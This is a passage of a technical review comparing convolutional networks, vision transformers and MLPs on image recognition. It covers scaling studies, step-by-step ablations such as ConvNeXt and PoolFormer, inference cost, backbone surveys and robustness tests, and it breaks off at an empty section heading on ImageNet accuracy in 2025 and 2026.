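In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pre-trained a stronger CNN family, NFNet, with a compute budget similar to those of the largest ViTs. They left the architecture unchanged and trained networks of several depths and widths on JFT-4B, for between a quarter of a pass and eight passes over the data. They tuned the learning rate separately for each training length.

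The CNNs' loss on 130,000 held-out images fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as compute grew from 400 to 110,000 TPUv4-core-hours. CNNs therefore follow the same kind of scaling law as ViTs. Since such a law doesn't favor either family, the comparison has to rest on their accuracy at equal compute.

After fine-tuning, the largest network, NFNet-F7+, reached 90.3% on ImageNet. Smith and colleagues compared it with published ViT results. A TPUv4 core has roughly twice the theoretical speed of a TPUv3 core, so they timed the ViTs' original code on TPUv4 to estimate how long those runs would have taken on that hardware.

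| Network | Type | ImageNet | TPUv4-core-hours | TPUv3-core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolution | 90.3 | 110,000 | 250,000 (estimate) |
| ViT-g/14 | attention | 90.2 | 120,000 (estimate) | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | attention | 90.3 | 130,000 (estimate) | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | attention | 90.45 | 280,000 (estimate) | over 500,000 |

On TPUv4, the CNN used 8% fewer core-hours than ViT-g/14 and 15% fewer than SoViT. On TPUv3, it used 19% more than ViT-g/14 and 9% more than SoViT. The paper lists the CNN's TPUv3 figure as 250 core-hours, evidently meaning 250,000. Smith and colleagues note that they had optimized NFNets for TPUv4, so the small lead there is weak evidence for convolution.

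The compute figures are rough. Smith and colleagues estimated the compute used in their own runs "by eye" from the typical number of training steps per second. Restarted runs may also have skipped some training images, which the researchers suspect is why NFNet-F7+ did worse than expected at some compute budgets.

The data and fine-tuning also differ. The ViTs were trained on JFT-3B and the NFNets on JFT-4B. Zhai and colleagues found that switching from JFT-300M to JFT-3B raised ImageNet accuracy by about a point even without longer training, so the version of JFT can matter, though the step from 3 to 4 billion images is much smaller. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned with sharpness-aware minimization and tested at 480 pixels, while the ViTs used 518.

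ViT-G/14 used about 2.3 times the compute of ViT-g/14 and gained a quarter of a point on ImageNet. At that rate, a difference of 0.1 points, or 50 images, corresponds to a factor of 1.4 in compute, and a fourfold advantage would appear as about 0.4 points. These problems make the study too imprecise to show which family needs 20% less compute, but its results are hard to reconcile with a fourfold advantage for ViT on ImageNet.

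### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from which CNN is compared with ViT. NFNet-F4+ took almost the same compute to pre-train as the largest ResNet in the ViT study and scored about two points higher on ImageNet, although its designers also used their own fine-tuning recipe. That gain is large enough to erase ViT's advantage over ResNets in that study. Smith and colleagues criticize many papers for comparing ViT with the original ResNet, and they see "no strong evidence" that pre-trained ViTs outperform CNNs in a fair comparison.

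The choice of test also contributes, because Smith and colleagues report fine-tuned accuracy only on ImageNet, where ViT's compute advantage over ResNets was already only about twofold. It is unknown whether NFNet-F7+ would also match the ViTs on flowers, pets or medical images, and the ViT study gives some reason to doubt it.

A comparison would be more reliable if one team trained both families on the same images and fitted a curve of error against compute to each. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) does this for CLIP and MaMMUT, two kinds of network that learn from images paired with text. MaMMUT has the lower error only above a threshold of 10 to 100 exaFLOPs, so a comparison at one small budget would have missed its advantage at larger ones. The comparison wasn't designed to test convolution, but the same method would also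 work for that.

The recent comparison with the most closely matched training is Meta's *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (Zhu, Suri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers distilled the same teacher into ViTs and ConvNeXts (CNNs that borrow several design choices from transformers), using the same dataset and schedule for both. At the Base size, the ViT (86 million parameters) scored 52.4 on ADE20k, a test of labelling every pixel, and the ConvNeXt (89 million) scored 48.9. The ViT's lead was much larger at finding corresponding points in two pictures, 51.3 to 37.7. The ConvNeXt was better at estimating depth, with an error of 0.365 against 0.391.

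The teacher was a ViT, which may make it easier for another ViT to imitate. The comparison also matches the models on parameters and training images but not on compute, and it gives no ImageNet accuracy for the ConvNeXts. Still, it suggests that models that tie on ImageNet may not tie on tasks that depend on where things are in the image.

### Plain MLPs without patches

ViT and Mixer cut the image into patches and apply the same weights to each patch. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) used neither patches nor shared weights. They shrank images to 64 by 64 pixels, flattened the 12,288 values into one vector and passed it through a stack of dense layers.

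Trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k for 5,000 passes with augmentation, the best MLP reached 31.7% accuracy. A ResNet-18 reached 69.7%, though it had the advantage of full-size images. Pre-training on about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k helped a great deal. A 124-million-parameter MLP then scored 94.2% on CIFAR-10, slightly above a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, but only 43.3% on ImageNet-1k. Averaging its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised the ImageNet-1k score to 51.5%, which suggests that the network has trouble with off-centre objects.

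Without data augmentation, a smaller pre-trained MLP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.5% to 69.9%. The network learns from random crops and mirror images that an object keeps its label when it moves, a property largely built into a CNN's architecture.

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias. The CIFAR-10 result supports this, but on ImageNet the MLP is still far behind, and low resolution is probably only part of the reason. The gap makes Mixer weaker evidence that assumptions about images are unnecessary, because its patches and shared weights seem to contribute a lot to its accuracy.

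The error of these MLPs also follows a power law, but the best way to spend extra compute is different than for CNNs. With ten times the compute, the best MLP has 2.2 times as many parameters and trains on 4.5 times as many images. Other vision networks are the right comparison. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that the parameters of a well-proportioned ViT should grow 2.5 times, which is close to the figure for MLPs. For NFNets, Smith and colleagues recommend increasing size and number of passes by about 3.2 times each. Bachmann and colleagues instead contrast the MLPs with language transformers, where size and data also grow by about 3.2 times each.

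One would expect this order (CNN, ViT, MLP) if networks with weaker assumptions need more examples. The data experiments point the same way, but I would not rely on the order alone, because the three studies use different datasets and error measures, and the NFNet rule counts repeated passes rather than new images.

### The cost of running a trained network

Two networks that take the same compute to train can need very different amounts to run. SoViT-400m/14 and ViT-g/14 were trained with almost equal compute, but at 518 pixels SoViT-400m/14 needs 1,374 billion operations per image and ViT-g/14 needs 3,208 billion. For anyone who plans to classify billions of images, the compute needed to run the network matters more than the compute needed to train it.

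*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) gives measured speeds for three networks that classify images of gastrointestinal disease. MobileViT-S is a small hybrid of convolution and attention.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | MobileViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one image, Nvidia T4 | 5.4 ms | 13.1 ms | 7.6 ms |
| Images per second, T4, 32-bit numbers | 337 | 88 | 444 |
| Images per second, T4, 16-bit numbers | 763 | 289 | 663 |
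| Time for one image, Intel Xeon processor | 69 ms | 177 ms | 53.5 ms |

ResNet-50 is 2.4 to 3.8 times as fast as ViT-B/16 in these tests, mostly because ViT-B/16 is larger and needs about 4.3 times the arithmetic at 224 pixels. But ViT-B/16 performs more operations per second, especially with 16-bit numbers.

Whether ViTs or CNNs run faster depends on the chip. *A Study on Inference Latency for Vision Transformers on Mobile Devices* (2025) compares ViTs with 102 CNNs on phones and finds the ViTs consistently slower for similar FLOPs. One ViT with 5.00 billion FLOPs took 1.75 times as long as a CNN with 4.95 billion. On Google's TPUv3, Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured similar speeds for ViTs and comparable ResNets. They also found that large ViTs needed less memory, so more images fitted on a chip at once.

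Image resolution also affects which network is the better choice, because attention's compute grows quadratically with the number of image patches. Zhu and colleagues timed their networks on an iPhone 15 Pro and recommend ConvNeXt for high-resolution images and ViT for low-resolution ones. *Which Transformer to Favor* (Nauen, Palacio and colleagues, 2023) benchmarked more than 45 models, mostly efficient variants of ViT, and found that using a larger model is generally a more efficient way to gain accuracy than using larger images. Hybrids of attention and convolution were especially memory-efficient.

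Attention can also work without comparing every pair of patches. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which patches exchange information only through a small set of extra tokens, called cores. With N patches and C cores, each layer computes 2NC + C² attention scores instead of N². For a 512-pixel image with 16-pixel patches and 64 cores, that is about 135,000 scores instead of 1.05 million. When both were distilled from DINOv3, this network scored 82.18% on ImageNet and an ordinary ViT-B/16 scored 82.30%.

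## Replacing one part at a time under the same training recipe

NFNet and ViT differ in dozens of ways, so comparing their accuracies can't show which difference matters. Some researchers have instead changed one part of a network, trained it again and measured the effect. They disagree about what makes these networks accurate. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, credit the layout of alternating token mixing and channel mixing that ViT and the MLP networks share. Trockman and Kolter (2022), in *Patches Are All You Need?*, suspect that much of the accuracy comes from using patches. The older explanation is that attention makes ViT accurate.

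### A better recipe for ResNet-50

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, kept the ResNet-50 architecture fixed and searched for the best way to train it. The standard PyTorch version scores 76.1% on ImageNet. Their recipes raised this to 78.1% with 100 passes over the training images, 79.8% with 300 and 80.4% with 600. They used strong augmentation, a different optimizer and a loss that treats blended images differently. When MixUp or CutMix combines images of a dog and a car, the usual loss splits the target between the two labels, while theirs counts both as fully present. The new loss raised accuracy by about half a point.

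The gain mostly disappeared on other datasets. After fine-tuning, the old weights and the 600-pass weights both scored 97.9% on Flowers-102, and they differed by only 0.2 points on a dataset of cars.

The recipe also didn't suit every network. Without further tuning, the 600-pass version raised ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 82.0%, but it lowered EfficientNet-B4 from 82.9% to 81.6% and ViT-B from 81.8% to 80.4%. To show how much the fit between recipe and network matters, Wightman and colleagues tuned one 300-pass recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a ViT of about the same size, then trained each network with both recipes.

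| Network | Test images | ResNet-50's recipe | DeiT-S's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet validation | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| DeiT-S | ImageNet validation | 79.6 | 80.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-V2 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| DeiT-S | ImageNet-V2 | 68.1 | 69.2 |

On the validation images, each network scores higher than the other when both are trained with its recipe, so their ranking depends on which recipe they share. When each network uses its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points on the validation images and 1.3 on ImageNet-V2, with about 12% more FLOPs.

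Accuracy also varies with the random seed. Over 100 seeds, ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so a difference of 0.2 points between two single runs is weak evidence that one model is better.

### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, started from ResNet-50 and changed its design step by step to resemble Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, but without adding attention. Every row after the first uses the same 300-epoch training recipe, which is close to the recipes used for DeiT and Swin, and each accuracy is an average over three seeds.

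| Network after each change | ImageNet | FLOPs (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, old recipe | 76.1 | 4.09 |
| Modern recipe | 78.8 | 4.09 |
| 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks in the four stages, instead of 3, 4, 6 and 3 | 79.4 | 4.53 |
| First layer cuts the image into 4-by-4 patches | 79.5 | 4.42 |
| Depth-wise convolution | 78.3 | 2.35 |
| 96 channels in the first stage instead of 64 | 80.5 | 5.27 |
| Blocks that widen in the middle, like a transformer's MLP | 80.6 | 4.64 |
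| Depth-wise convolution moved to the start of the block | 79.9 | 4.07 |
| 7-by-7 filters instead of 3-by-3 | 80.6 | 4.15 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 80.6 | 4.15 |
| One activation function per block | 81.3 | 4.15 |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.4 | 4.15 |
| Layer instead of batch normalization | 81.5 | 4.46 |
| Separate layers to shrink the grid (ConvNeXt-T) | 82.0 | 4.49 |
| Swin-T, for comparison | 81.3 | 4.50 |

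A depth-wise convolution filters each channel separately, and one-by-one convolutions combine the channels. This separates token mixing from channel mixing, as in ViT and Mixer.

The training recipe accounts for 2.7 of the 5.8 points gained, and several design changes together account for the rest. Switching to depth-wise convolution lowers accuracy, and widening the network then more than makes up for the loss but increases FLOPs. The larger filters add 0.7 points, which only recovers what the network lost when the convolution moved to the start of the block, though the two changes together save about 10% of the FLOPs. Removing most of the activation functions adds another 0.7 points without adding FLOPs. The effect of each change also depends on the ones before it, so a different order could give different gains.

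ConvNeXt-T ends 0.7 points ahead of Swin-T at equal FLOPs. The lead shrinks to 0.1 points at a larger size, where the same changes to ResNet-200 give 83.6% and Swin-B scores 83.5%. Liu and colleagues took the Swin scores from the Swin paper and chose their changes by validation accuracy, so a small advantage for ConvNeXt is to be expected. Still, a CNN matched Swin without attention. It also did so with more data, scoring 86.8% at Base size against 86.4% for Swin-B after both were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned at 384 pixels.

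Matching ViT is a harder test for a 7-by-7 filter than matching Swin, because ViT's attention covers the whole image while Swin's is limited to 7-by-7 windows. Liu and colleagues therefore also put their blocks into a ViT-style layout, with the same 14-by-14 grid in every layer. They used more blocks than ViT (18 instead of 12 at the Small and Base sizes) to match its parameters and FLOPs.

| Size | ConvNeXt blocks in ViT's layout | ViT |
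|---|---|---|
| Small | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| Base | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| Large | 82.6 | 82.6 |

These are ties, but the ViT scores come from earlier papers with their own recipes. The Small ViT is DeiT-S, which reached 80.4% with the recipe that Wightman and colleagues tuned for it. Similar tuning might help the convolutional version too.

### Changing only the token mixing

Touvron and colleagues made a more direct replacement in ResMLP-S12, changing only how patches exchange information. They kept the patches, the channel-mixing MLP and the training recipe.

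| Token mixing in ResMLP-S12 | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | FLOPs (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 43.1 | 2.8 |
| Depth-wise 3-by-3 convolution | 76.3 | 64.6 | 2.8 |
| Dense layer (the standard version) | 76.6 | 64.4 | 3.0 |
| Depth-wise 3-by-3, then one-by-one convolution | 77.0 | 65.5 | 3.2 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 77.3 | 65.7 | 4.3 |
| Full 3-by-3 convolution | 77.3 | 65.7 | 6.0 |

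Without token mixing, the network processes each patch separately and averages the results at the end. It still identifies more than half of the images, but it loses 20 points of accuracy. All five versions with token mixing recover this loss, and they score within one point of each other. The depth-wise convolution performs about as well as the dense layer, with 3,456 weights per layer instead of 38,416. A 3-by-3 filter only reaches neighbouring patches, but over 12 layers information can travel 12 patches in each direction, almost the full width of the grid.

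The full convolution adds 0.7 points but doubles the FLOPs. Doubling the number of layers instead is a better use of the same FLOPs, and the resulting model, ResMLP-S24, scores 79.4%. Replacing ResMLP's simple rescaling with layer normalization adds 1.1 points, more than any of the changes to token mixing.

In *Do You Even Need Attention?*, Melas-Kyriazi (2021) replaced each attention layer in ViT with an MLP across patches, which gives a network much like Mixer. Trained with DeiT's settings, the Base version reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 79.9% listed for DeiT-B, although the DeiT paper reports 81.8%. At the Tiny size, the MLP version reached 61.4% and DeiT reached 72.2%.

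Melas-Kyriazi concludes that ViT may owe its accuracy more to patches and training than to attention. The results support this only weakly, because removing attention lowered accuracy by at least five points at the Base size and almost eleven at the Tiny size, but the settings had been tuned for a network with attention. ResMLP-S12 scores 76.6% with a quarter of the parameters of Melas-Kyriazi's Base network, so a better recipe and other design details can recover part of the lost accuracy.

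Melas-Kyriazi also tried the opposite replacement, using attention across channels in place of the channel-mixing MLP in a Tiny network. The network had reached only 28.2% accuracy when he stopped the run after 100 passes through the training data.

### Plain averaging in PoolFormer

If the shared layout matters most, a very crude form of token mixing should do. Yu and colleagues tested this with PoolFormer, which replaces attention with an average over each token's 3-by-3 neighbourhood:

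```
mix(x) = average of the 3-by-3 neighbourhood - x
```

The operation subtracts x because the residual connection adds it back. It has no trainable weights, yet PoolFormer-M36 scored 82.1% on ImageNet with 8.8 billion FLOPs. DeiT-B and ResMLP-B24 both score slightly lower and need two to three times as many FLOPs. Yu and colleagues named the shared layout MetaFormer and concluded that it contributes more to accuracy than the choice of token mixing.

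PoolFormer has four stages and shrinks the grid from 56 by 56 to 7 by 7, as CNNs do, while ViT-B/16 and ResMLP-B24 keep a 14 by 14 grid throughout. PoolFormer also shrinks the grid with overlapping convolutions, and its averaging over neighbours is a convolution with fixed weights. Its results therefore show that a classifier can be accurate without attention, but they are little evidence of whether it can be accurate without locality.

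Experiments on the smallest version, PoolFormer-S12, hold the four-stage layout fixed:

| Token mixing in PoolFormer-S12 | ImageNet | FLOPs (billion) | Trainable parameters (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Random matrix, never trained | 75.8 | 3.3 | 11.9 |
| Averaging (the standard version) | 77.2 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Averaging, with dense layers in the last two stages | 77.9 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
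| Depth-wise convolution | 78.1 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Averaging, with attention in the last two stages | 81.0 | 2.5 | 16.5 |

Removing token mixing lowers accuracy by 2.9 points here, compared with 20 in ResMLP. Yu and colleagues see the resulting 74.3% as support for their view. A simpler explanation for the small drop is that the version labelled "none" still mixes information between parts of the image. It has four overlapping convolutions, with filters 7, 3, 3 and 3 wide, which together make each final token depend on an area of 63 by 63 pixels. In ResMLP without mixing, each token depends on a single patch of 16 by 16 pixels.

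Other parts of the layout do seem indispensable. Accuracy falls to 46.1% without normalization, to 5.7% without the channel-mixing MLPs, and to 0.1% without residual connections, which is the level of random guessing. The drop to 5.7% is partly because removing the MLPs also removes almost four fifths of the parameters.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that attention still helps. Using it in two of the four stages raises accuracy by 3.8 points. It also makes the network larger, but the added size doesn't explain the gain. PoolFormer-S24, which uses averaging throughout, is larger still (21 million parameters and 3.4 billion FLOPs) but scores lower, at 80.3%. Dense layers in the same two stages add only 0.7 points.

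### Patches and convolutional stems

Trockman and Kolter kept ViT's patches and replaced everything else with convolutions. Their network, ConvMixer, turns each patch into a token and then alternates depth-wise and one-by-one convolutions, keeping the token grid the same size throughout. The main version uses 7 by 7 pixel patches and 9 by 9 filters, and has 52 million parameters. It scored 81.4% on ImageNet, against 79.6% for a ResNet-152 trained with the same recipe and 81.8% for DeiT-B.

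ConvMixer compares well at equal parameter counts, but its small patches make it slow to run. It splits a 224-pixel image into 1,024 patches, and its layer sizes imply about 51 billion FLOPs per image, almost three times as many as DeiT-B needs. In Trockman and Kolter's speed test, ConvMixer processed 134 images per second and DeiT-B processed 792. With larger patches of 14 by 14 pixels, the same ConvMixer ran four times faster, but its accuracy fell to 78.9%. A deeper version with these larger patches and a better recipe reached 80.2%. That is 1.6 points below DeiT-B at roughly similar FLOPs, though the deeper ConvMixer trained for half as many passes through the data.

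ResMLP-S12 shows the same trade-off. Halving its patch width raises accuracy from 76.6% to 79.1% and multiplies the FLOPs by almost five. Smaller patches improve accuracy largely by giving the network more tokens. Neither result shows that cutting an image into patches is better than reading it with overlapping filters. Trockman and Kolter acknowledge that patch size is a confounder and that separating the effect of patches from that of other choices needs more experiments.

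Two experiments come closer, and neither shows an advantage for patches. In the ConvNeXt sequence, replacing ResNet's overlapping first layers with 4-by-4 patches changed accuracy by 0.15 points, less than the standard deviation across seeds at that step. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021) did the reverse, replacing ViT's patch layer with a convolutional stem, a short stack of ordinary convolutions at the start of the network. In a model of about ViT-S's size, four 3-by-3 convolutions, each moving two pixels at a time, shrink the image from 224 by 224 to the usual 14 by 14, and a one-by-one convolution then produces the tokens. They removed one transformer block to keep FLOPs equal.

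Replacing ViT's stem with a convolutional one raised ImageNet accuracy by about one to two points in models from 1 to 36 billion FLOPs, with either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k as training data. The network also learned faster, was less sensitive to learning rate and weight decay, and could be trained with stochastic gradient descent without a large loss of accuracy. In these comparisons, ViT beat the best CNNs only when it had the convolutional stem.

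Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain to some convolutional bias early in the network. Locality may not be the only reason, because the stem also adds normalization and nonlinear functions that the patch layer lacks. *Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* (2021) credits the steadier training to the stem's scaled ReLU structure (ReLU sets negative values to zero). Either way, patches conveniently shorten the list of tokens, but the evidence that they improve accuracy is weak.

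The result seems to conflict with Dosovitskiy and colleagues' finding that large hybrids did no better than plain ViTs. Xiao and colleagues point out that those hybrids began with about 40 convolutional layers, and suggest that using only a few may work better. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also used different training data, JFT-300M.

### Attention on top of good convolutions

The 3.8-point gain in the PoolFormer comparison overstates what attention adds to a good CNN, because averaging is a weak substitute for attention. Two later MetaFormer networks allow a better comparison. ConvFormer uses convolution in all four stages, while CAFormer uses convolution in the first two and attention in the last two. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) lists both and introduces a similar pair, called PolyNeXt. All the networks were trained only on ImageNet-1k.

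| Pair | Convolution only | Attention in the last two stages | Gain | Extra FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvFormer and CAFormer, S18 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 0.6 | 5% |
| ConvFormer and CAFormer, S36 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 0.4 | 5% |
| PolyNeXt, Tiny | 80.2 | 80.9 | 0.7 | 8% |
| PolyNeXt, Small | 83.9 | 84.3 | 0.4 | 10% |

Attention adds about half a point in every pair. The extra FLOPs can't explain much of this gain in the first two pairs, since nearly doubling ConvFormer's FLOPs, from S18 to S36, adds only 1.1 points. Still, attention helps far less than the early ViT results suggested, and the networks that benefit still rely on convolution where the grid is finest. ViT and ConvNeXt blocks tie in the same layout, which suggests that using attention throughout has no such advantage at this scale. *DualFormer* (November 2026) runs different kinds of token mixing in parallel, whereas CAFormer switches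 from one kind to another between stages.

Wang and colleagues built PolyNeXt to test another ingredient, the activation functions. In place of GELU, their channel-mixing layer multiplies two linear combinations of the input, entry by entry:

```
PolyMLP(x) = Wo((Wa x) × (Wb x))
```

The output is a degree-two polynomial in the input, and stacking layers raises the degree. The convolutions use a similar product, and the attention layers replace the exponential in softmax with a fourth power. At the Small size, PolyNeXt scores 0.9 points higher than ConvFormer and 0.7 points higher than CAFormer with about the same number of parameters.

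Those leads don't come from the products alone. PolyNeXt also uses 23% to 29% more FLOPs than the networks it is compared with, has narrower layers in a deeper stack, adds extra skip connections and trains with stronger regularization. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell each time they put activation functions back into their design. That is good evidence that a MetaFormer-style network can work without them, but GELU may be at a disadvantage in a design built around products, just as an MLP is when trained with DeiT's settings.

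## Surveys of released models, and where accuracy stands now

Experiments that change one part of a network at a time need a new training run for every change, so most use small networks and only ImageNet. Surveys run the same tests on networks that other groups have already trained and released. This lets researchers cover many tasks, but they can't control the data or training recipe used for each network. A survey can therefore help a user choose which network to download, but it seldom shows whether a network does well because of its architecture or its pre-training.

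### Battle of the Backbones

A backbone is the part of a vision system that turns an image into features for a task such as classification or detection. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) tested about two dozen pre-trained backbones in more than 1,500 training runs. The backbones included ResNets, ConvNeXts, ViTs and SwinV2, an improved Swin, but no MLP networks. Some were trained with ImageNet labels, some on images without labels (self-supervised learning), and others with CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network to match pictures with their captions.

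Goldblum and colleagues tested the backbones on classification with six datasets, object detection, segmentation (outlining objects), image retrieval, and classification and detection on images unlike the training images. They gave each backbone a hyperparameter search of the same size. To combine results in different units, they converted them to z-scores, the number of standard deviations by which a backbone did better or worse than the average of all backbones on that test.

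ConvNeXt-Base, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, came first overall and led in detection, segmentation, retrieval and the classification of unfamiliar kinds of images. SwinV2-Base was second overall and first in ordinary classification, and a plain ViT-Base trained with CLIP on about 2 billion captioned images was third. The small models finished in a similar order, with ConvNeXt-Tiny ahead of SwinV2-Tiny and a self-supervised ViT-Small. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that researchers should move on from plain ViTs.

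That advice looks less secure when the networks are pre-trained on the same data. The table uses their scores for networks pre-trained on ImageNet labels and then fine-tuned. The last column averages the results on satellite images, flowers, CIFAR-100, chest X-rays and aircraft.

| Pre-training data | Network | ImageNet-1k | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | ViT-Base | 79.15 | 86.03 |
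| ImageNet-1k | ConvNeXt-Base | 83.88 | 86.13 |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-Base | 84.53 | 89.23 |
| ImageNet-21k | ConvNeXt-Base | 85.87 | 89.17 |
| ImageNet-21k | SwinV2-Base | 87.10 | 91.17 |

ConvNeXt leads ViT on ImageNet, but the two tie on the other five datasets at both levels of pre-training. The ViT-Base in the first row is also a weak example, scoring 2.6 points below DeiT-B. SwinV2's two-point lead comes entirely from the aircraft dataset, and SwinV2 had an extra round of training on ImageNet-1k.

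ConvNeXt must therefore owe much of its overall win to tasks other than classification, where the test procedure probably hurt ViT. Detectors usually combine feature grids of several sizes, which ConvNeXt and Swin produce naturally and a plain ViT does not. Goldblum and colleagues kept architecture-specific changes to a minimum, leaving out a method of building those grids that they knew suited ViT better. They also avoided the very long training runs that help ViTs in detection. These choices are fair to a user with a limited budget, but they make the survey poor evidence of how well a ViT can detect objects.

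The survey also covered only fairly small networks. Apart from the image generator Stable Diffusion, nothing in it was larger than ConvNeXt-Base, which has 89 million parameters. Among the ViTs, the rank correlation between overall score and the amount of pre-training data was 0.72, against 0.33 among the CNNs. For parameter count, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.35. Goldblum and colleagues warn that larger transformers might outperform CNNs. I think these correlations support that only weakly, because the ViTs with more data had often been trained by a different method too.

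They also found that transformers gained more than CNNs from fine-tuning the whole network, while CNNs did comparatively well with the backbone frozen. A survey that uses only linear probes may therefore favor CNNs.

### ConvNeXt and ViT at equal ImageNet accuracy

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared fewer networks but matched them more closely. Their comparison is not fully independent, since Zhuang Liu also led the work on ConvNeXt. One pair, a ConvNeXt-Base and a ViT-B/16, had supervised pre-training on ImageNet-21k, and both networks score 85.5% on ImageNet. The second pair was trained with CLIP on 400 million captioned images, without ImageNet labels. These two classify an image by finding the class name that fits it best, and score 66.3% and 67.0%.

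One of the properties they measured was calibration, or how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. If a network is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, here 15 of them, and averages the gaps:

```
ECE = Σ (size of bin / n) × |accuracy in bin - average confidence in bin|
```

An error of 0.025 means an average gap of 2.5 percentage points.

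They also measured shape bias, using pictures that combine the outline of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The score is the number of decisions that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

| Measure | ConvNeXt, supervised | ViT, supervised | ConvNeXt, CLIP | ViT, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 85.5 | 85.5 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
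| VTAB average, linear probe | 71.0 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Calibration error, ImageNet | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.073 |
| Decisions by shape | 33.3 | 39.8 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| Accuracy on computer-generated scenes | 32.2 | 29.4 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet accuracy, enlarged three times | 68.5 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet accuracy, shifted by 100 pixels | 83.2 | 82.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 |

Vishniakov and colleagues recommend the supervised ConvNeXt for tasks that resemble ImageNet. It transferred better than the supervised ViT, especially on VTAB's structured tasks, where it scored 50.0 against 45.4. But they tested transfer with linear probes, a setting in which Goldblum and colleagues found CNNs comparatively strong. The difference also disappears between the CLIP-trained ConvNeXt and ViT, so it can't be a general property of the two architectures.

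The calibration result is even less stable. Goldblum and colleagues also measured calibration on ImageNet for a ConvNeXt-Base and a ViT-Base pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and found errors of 0.03 and 0.01 respectively. The ConvNeXt figure agrees with the one from Vishniakov and colleagues, but their ViT was worse calibrated than ConvNeXt, not better. Their ViT came from DeiT III, a later training recipe for the same architecture. An earlier study found ViTs better calibrated than CNNs, but its CNNs were older designs such as ResNet.

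Shape bias also depends on training. The supervised ViTs relied on shape more than the supervised ConvNeXts at every size, with a shape bias of 57.1% versus 41.3% for the largest models. Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that small filters encourage a network to learn local texture. But the order reversed among the largest CLIP models, where ConvNeXt reached 67.0% and ViT 58.5%, so small filters may favour texture under supervised training but don't force a network to depend on it.

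Shifting the image by 100 pixels lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for the supervised ConvNeXt and 2.9 for the supervised ViT, and by 4.5 and 4.8 points for their CLIP counterparts. These small gaps are the most surprising result, because translation equivariance should help ConvNeXt when an object moves. ViT seems to have learned nearly all of this tolerance from its training images. The supervised networks differed far more when the image was enlarged, though neither architecture has any built-in tolerance to changes of scale.

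### Shifted and corrupted images

Researchers test robustness with images that differ from the training set in known ways. ImageNet-R has 30,000 drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise and fog. ObjectNet shows household objects in odd positions and against unusual backgrounds.

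Early studies often found transformers more robust than CNNs, but many compared a ViT trained with a modern recipe to an ordinary ResNet. Bai, Mei and colleagues matched the training in *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?* (2021). A CNN trained with the transformer's recipe could resist adversarial attacks (small pixel changes chosen to cause errors) about as well as a transformer. The transformer still did better on images from a different distribution than the training data, which the researchers attributed mainly to its architecture. *Can CNNs Be More Robust than Transformers?* (2022) found that they can. Its CNNs split the image into patches, used larger filters and had fewer activation and normalization layers, much like ConvNeXt, and they matched or beat transformers in robustness without any attention.

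The later surveys fit this second result better. In Goldblum and colleagues' combined score for shifted images, ConvNeXt-Base ranked first, SwinV2-Base second and the CLIP-trained ViT-Base third. They also found ViTs more vulnerable than CNNs to adversarial attacks. Vishniakov and colleagues tested seven variants of ImageNet and found that ConvNeXt and ViT scored about the same on average, under both kinds of training. In their conclusion they list robustness among the advantages of the supervised ConvNeXt, but the averages don't support this.

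Training method affected the results more visibly than architecture did. The CLIP networks beat the supervised ones on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, although they were about 18 points less accurate on ImageNet itself. The supervised networks did better on most of the other variants, probably because they had trained on exactly the classes in the test.

### ImageNet accuracy in 2025 and 2026

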